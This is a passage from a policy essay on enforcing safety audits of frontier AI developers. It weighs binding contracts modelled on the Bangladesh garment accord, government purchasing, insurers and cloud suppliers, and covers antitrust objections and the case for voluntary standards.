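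This accord was a contract. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. Brands promised to make their suppliers carry out repairs, to help make the repairs affordable, and to stop buying from suppliers that refused. Disputes went first to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then go to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

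The unions used this clause in 2016, when they brought cases against two global brands, whose names were never made public. They claimed that the brands had failed to get their suppliers to finish repairs on time and had not made sure that the work was affordable. In 2017 the arbitrators ruled that the cases could go ahead. Both brands then settled, so the arbitrators never decided whether either had broken the agreement. One brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for factory repairs.

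Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American retailers formed a separate programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Its members had obligations to the programme, but unions were not parties to it and had no comparable right to take a retailer to arbitration. The Alliance also inspected factories and cut off suppliers that failed to make repairs.

By the end of 2018, both programmes reported that their factories had completed roughly nine-tenths of the repairs. These figures make it hard to show that the arbitration clause made a difference. But the programmes counted their own progress, and in 2016 labour-rights groups accused the Alliance of describing factories as on track when the accord's published data showed they were behind. The accord may also have influenced the Alliance, whose members would have looked bad for doing much less. The cases are better evidence that a large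 firm will pay to settle a binding claim than that binding claims make factories safer.

An AI version would need others to sign the contract in the unions' place, such as groups of employees, large customers or public-interest organisations. Each would have a right to see audits and bring a claim. The 2016 cases took more than a year to settle, which would be too slow to stop a release one week away. Even the emergency procedure of the International Chamber of Commerce, a leading arbitration body, allows up to 15 days for an order once the arbitrator has the file. The contract would therefore have to make a failed audit delay the release automatically, and the firm would have to ask an arbitrator to lift the delay.

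Damages for a breach would be hard to set. The $2.3 million settlement would not deter a leading AI developer in a race, so the contract would need to name a much larger sum. American courts generally enforce such a sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, not a punishment. Nobody has a good way to estimate what people outside the contract lose when a firm releases a model with weak controls. A right to publish the audit at once might be easier to enforce than damages, and might worry the firm more.

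A dominant firm may refuse to sign a contract that lets outsiders delay its products, because it has the most to lose. The clothing brands signed theirs after a disaster had filled the news with pictures of their labels in the rubble, and AI developers have not faced anything comparable.

### Customers, insurers and suppliers

The federal government could buy AI only from firms that have a working audit. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That maximum is about 0.05% of Alphabet's annual revenue, so losing the contract would hardly affect its decision about an audit. Losing other customers who follow the government's lead might matter more.

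Purchasing rules can also turn a voluntary promise into a statement to the government. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss. An employee can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity. If the market leader read the failed audit and then told an agency that its controls worked, any employee who had also read the audit would have a strong reason to come forward.

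Pressure from government purchasing wouldn't stop the release, and an administration can choose not to apply it. The present one seems unlikely to be strict. It also depends on the same few firms for the best models, so threatening to stop buying from the leader could hurt the government as well.

Insurers could refuse to cover a model that fails its audit, or charge more. They have an unusually good reason to want an accurate audit because they pay for accidents. But they can also decline to cover AI risks at all. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An insurer that uses them has no reason to inspect a developer's controls for that harm. A very rich developer can also go without insurance and pay for accidents itself. American nuclear operators can't, because the law requires them to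 carry liability insurance. This helps explain why their insurer's opinion matters to them.

Cloud providers have the most immediate power, since a developer can't serve customers without computers. A provider's contract could let it suspend service if the developer fails an audit. Chip makers have less power over an imminent release because the developer already has the chips. They could only threaten to withhold later deliveries.

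These suppliers aren't neutral. Google signed the accord, sells computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI, competes with both and owns part of Anthropic. If Google cut off OpenAI a week before a launch, OpenAI would reasonably suspect that the audit was an excuse. Nvidia, another signatory, has invested in several of its customers. Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI and Amazon owns one in Anthropic, but neither signed the accord. If Google were the market leader, it could use its own data centres and chips.

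| Proposal | Who learns of the failed audit | Who can stop the release | Cost of defiance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | A committee of the firm's board | The firm | None under the accord |
| Standards Authority, as planned | Undecided | Nobody outside the firm, on present plans | Not set |
| Hassabis's compulsory stage | The standards body, if its tests cover the controls | The standards body, in the United States | Not set, but the release would be unlawful |
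| Amodei's federal agency | The agency | The agency | Not set, but the release would be unlawful |
| California's recommendations | The verifier and probably the state | The state, in an emergency | Not set |
| Binding contract | The other parties | An arbitrator, or an automatic delay | Damages, and publicity if the contract allows it |
| Federal purchasing | The agency, if its contract requires disclosure | Nobody, though agencies can stop buying | Lost sales, and triple damages for a false claim |
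| Cloud supplier | The supplier, if its contract requires disclosure | The supplier | Loss of computing power |

### The competition objection

Two days before OpenAI confirmed its plans, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He wrote that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere later signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits his stated support for guardrails. He is also a competitor, so he would have reason to complain about rules that were good for the public but expensive for Cohere.

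His complaint combines two objections. The argument about rivals' costs goes roughly like this:

1. The leading developers will write the rules, or strongly influence them.
2. Following the rules will cost smaller developers more, relative to their size.
3. Customers or the law will require developers to follow them.
4. The rules will therefore protect the leaders from competition, whether or not they make AI safer.

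There is good evidence that the leading labs will write the Standards Authority's rules, since three of them are designing it. Even under Hassabis's plan, the leading labs would help develop the first tests, although the body he proposes would later write its own.

Compliance costs probably fall more heavily on smaller firms. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 4% of revenue for a firm with $500 million in annual revenue and 0.005% for Alphabet.

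Hassabis's answer is to exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. This protects most small developers but not a challenger that is about to catch up, since the rules would begin to apply just as it became a threat to the leaders. The standards body would also choose the benchmarks that define the frontier, so it could change them to include or exempt a particular rival. At first, the plan may instead burden the body's founders, because the initial evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers.

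It is still undecided whether anyone will have to follow the rules. If membership stays voluntary and customers don't care about it, the authority can do little to harm competition or improve safety. An authority with the power to stop the market leader could also shut out a challenger, so firms would have reason to try to capture any body strong enough to pass the hypothetical test.

Gomez also objects that the labs are forming a cartel, which raises the question of antitrust law. Sharing a test for biological risks is fairly safe legally, because each firm can still decide when to release its models. Agreeing to delay releases is much riskier, and Hassabis's plan includes the option of a coordinated slowdown. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from working together even when this would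 clearly benefit the public, and looks for ways to allow such work.

Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that it had banned competitive bidding to keep buildings safe. Encouragement from officials isn't enough either. In 1940 the Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved. According to 李, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. If the White House wanted the labs to slow down together, it would need Congress to protect them from antitrust law, or would have to impose the limit itself.

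Several remedies could reduce these dangers, though each has a known weakness. Open membership would let Cohere vote on the rules. But in the 1980s, an American fire-safety association's open membership allowed makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring to pay for many new members to join and vote against plastic pipes. The Supreme Court refused to exempt the leading steel-pipe maker from antitrust law. An AI body would need to limit the votes any one firm could control.

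Board seats for outsiders help if the outsiders remain independent. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, note that public representatives must outnumber industry on FINRA's board, but that some observers still worry about the public members' conflicts of interest. They propose keeping industry money out of writing the standards and having AI firms pay for shared testing equipment instead. Firms would commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad report. The access would cover models used only internally. The proposal would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups.

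Government supervision is probably the most important remedy because it also protects the Standards Authority from lawsuits. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against a North Carolina dental board, run mostly by practising dentists, that had driven cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the state. It held that a board controlled by competitors is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. If representatives of Google and Anthropic voted to hold back an OpenAI model, OpenAI could make a similar complaint about an unsupervised Standards Authority. The same vote would be much easier to defend if independent board members cast it and a federal agency could overrule them.

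### The case for keeping standards voluntary

The best reason to wait is that nobody yet knows how to test frontier models well. Nguyen and colleagues, who favour a strong body, say that the science is immature and that the body's early evaluations should be trusted only provisionally. A law that required every model to pass today's tests could block a safe model and allow a dangerous one. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete and that developers know things about their systems that regulators may not.

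Voluntary standards are also quick to adopt and easy to correct. Six firms signed the White House accord in one afternoon, while a law on the same subject might take years. If a safeguard proves useless, a firm can replace it without waiting for a legislature. Developers may also discuss their failures more freely when an admission can't lead to a fine.

Voluntary standards can also be too slow for the pace of AI development. David Robinson, who recently left a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the time between generations of models is now "measured in weeks" and that the accord is "no substitute for hard law". If models change that quickly, a firm can release several models while its industry is still discussing best practices.

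The argument that too little is known to write good rules is much stronger against fixed tests than against fixed duties. A law could require developers to give outsiders access, report incidents and hold back any model whose controls fail an audit, while leaving the technical details to a body that revises them every few months. Australia announced a plan along these lines in November 2026. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), developers would have to allow independent evaluation and follow standards as they change, and a new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government has not yet published a draft law or decided on thresholds and penalties.

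Hassabis's plan is another compromise. Firms would take the tests voluntarily at first, and the tests would become compulsory once they worked. But he sets no date for the change and doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough. A market leader that disliked being held back could keep finding faults in them, some of them real. If the tests became compulsory on a date set in advance, unless the supervising agency found them unfit, the leader would have a reason to help improve them instead.
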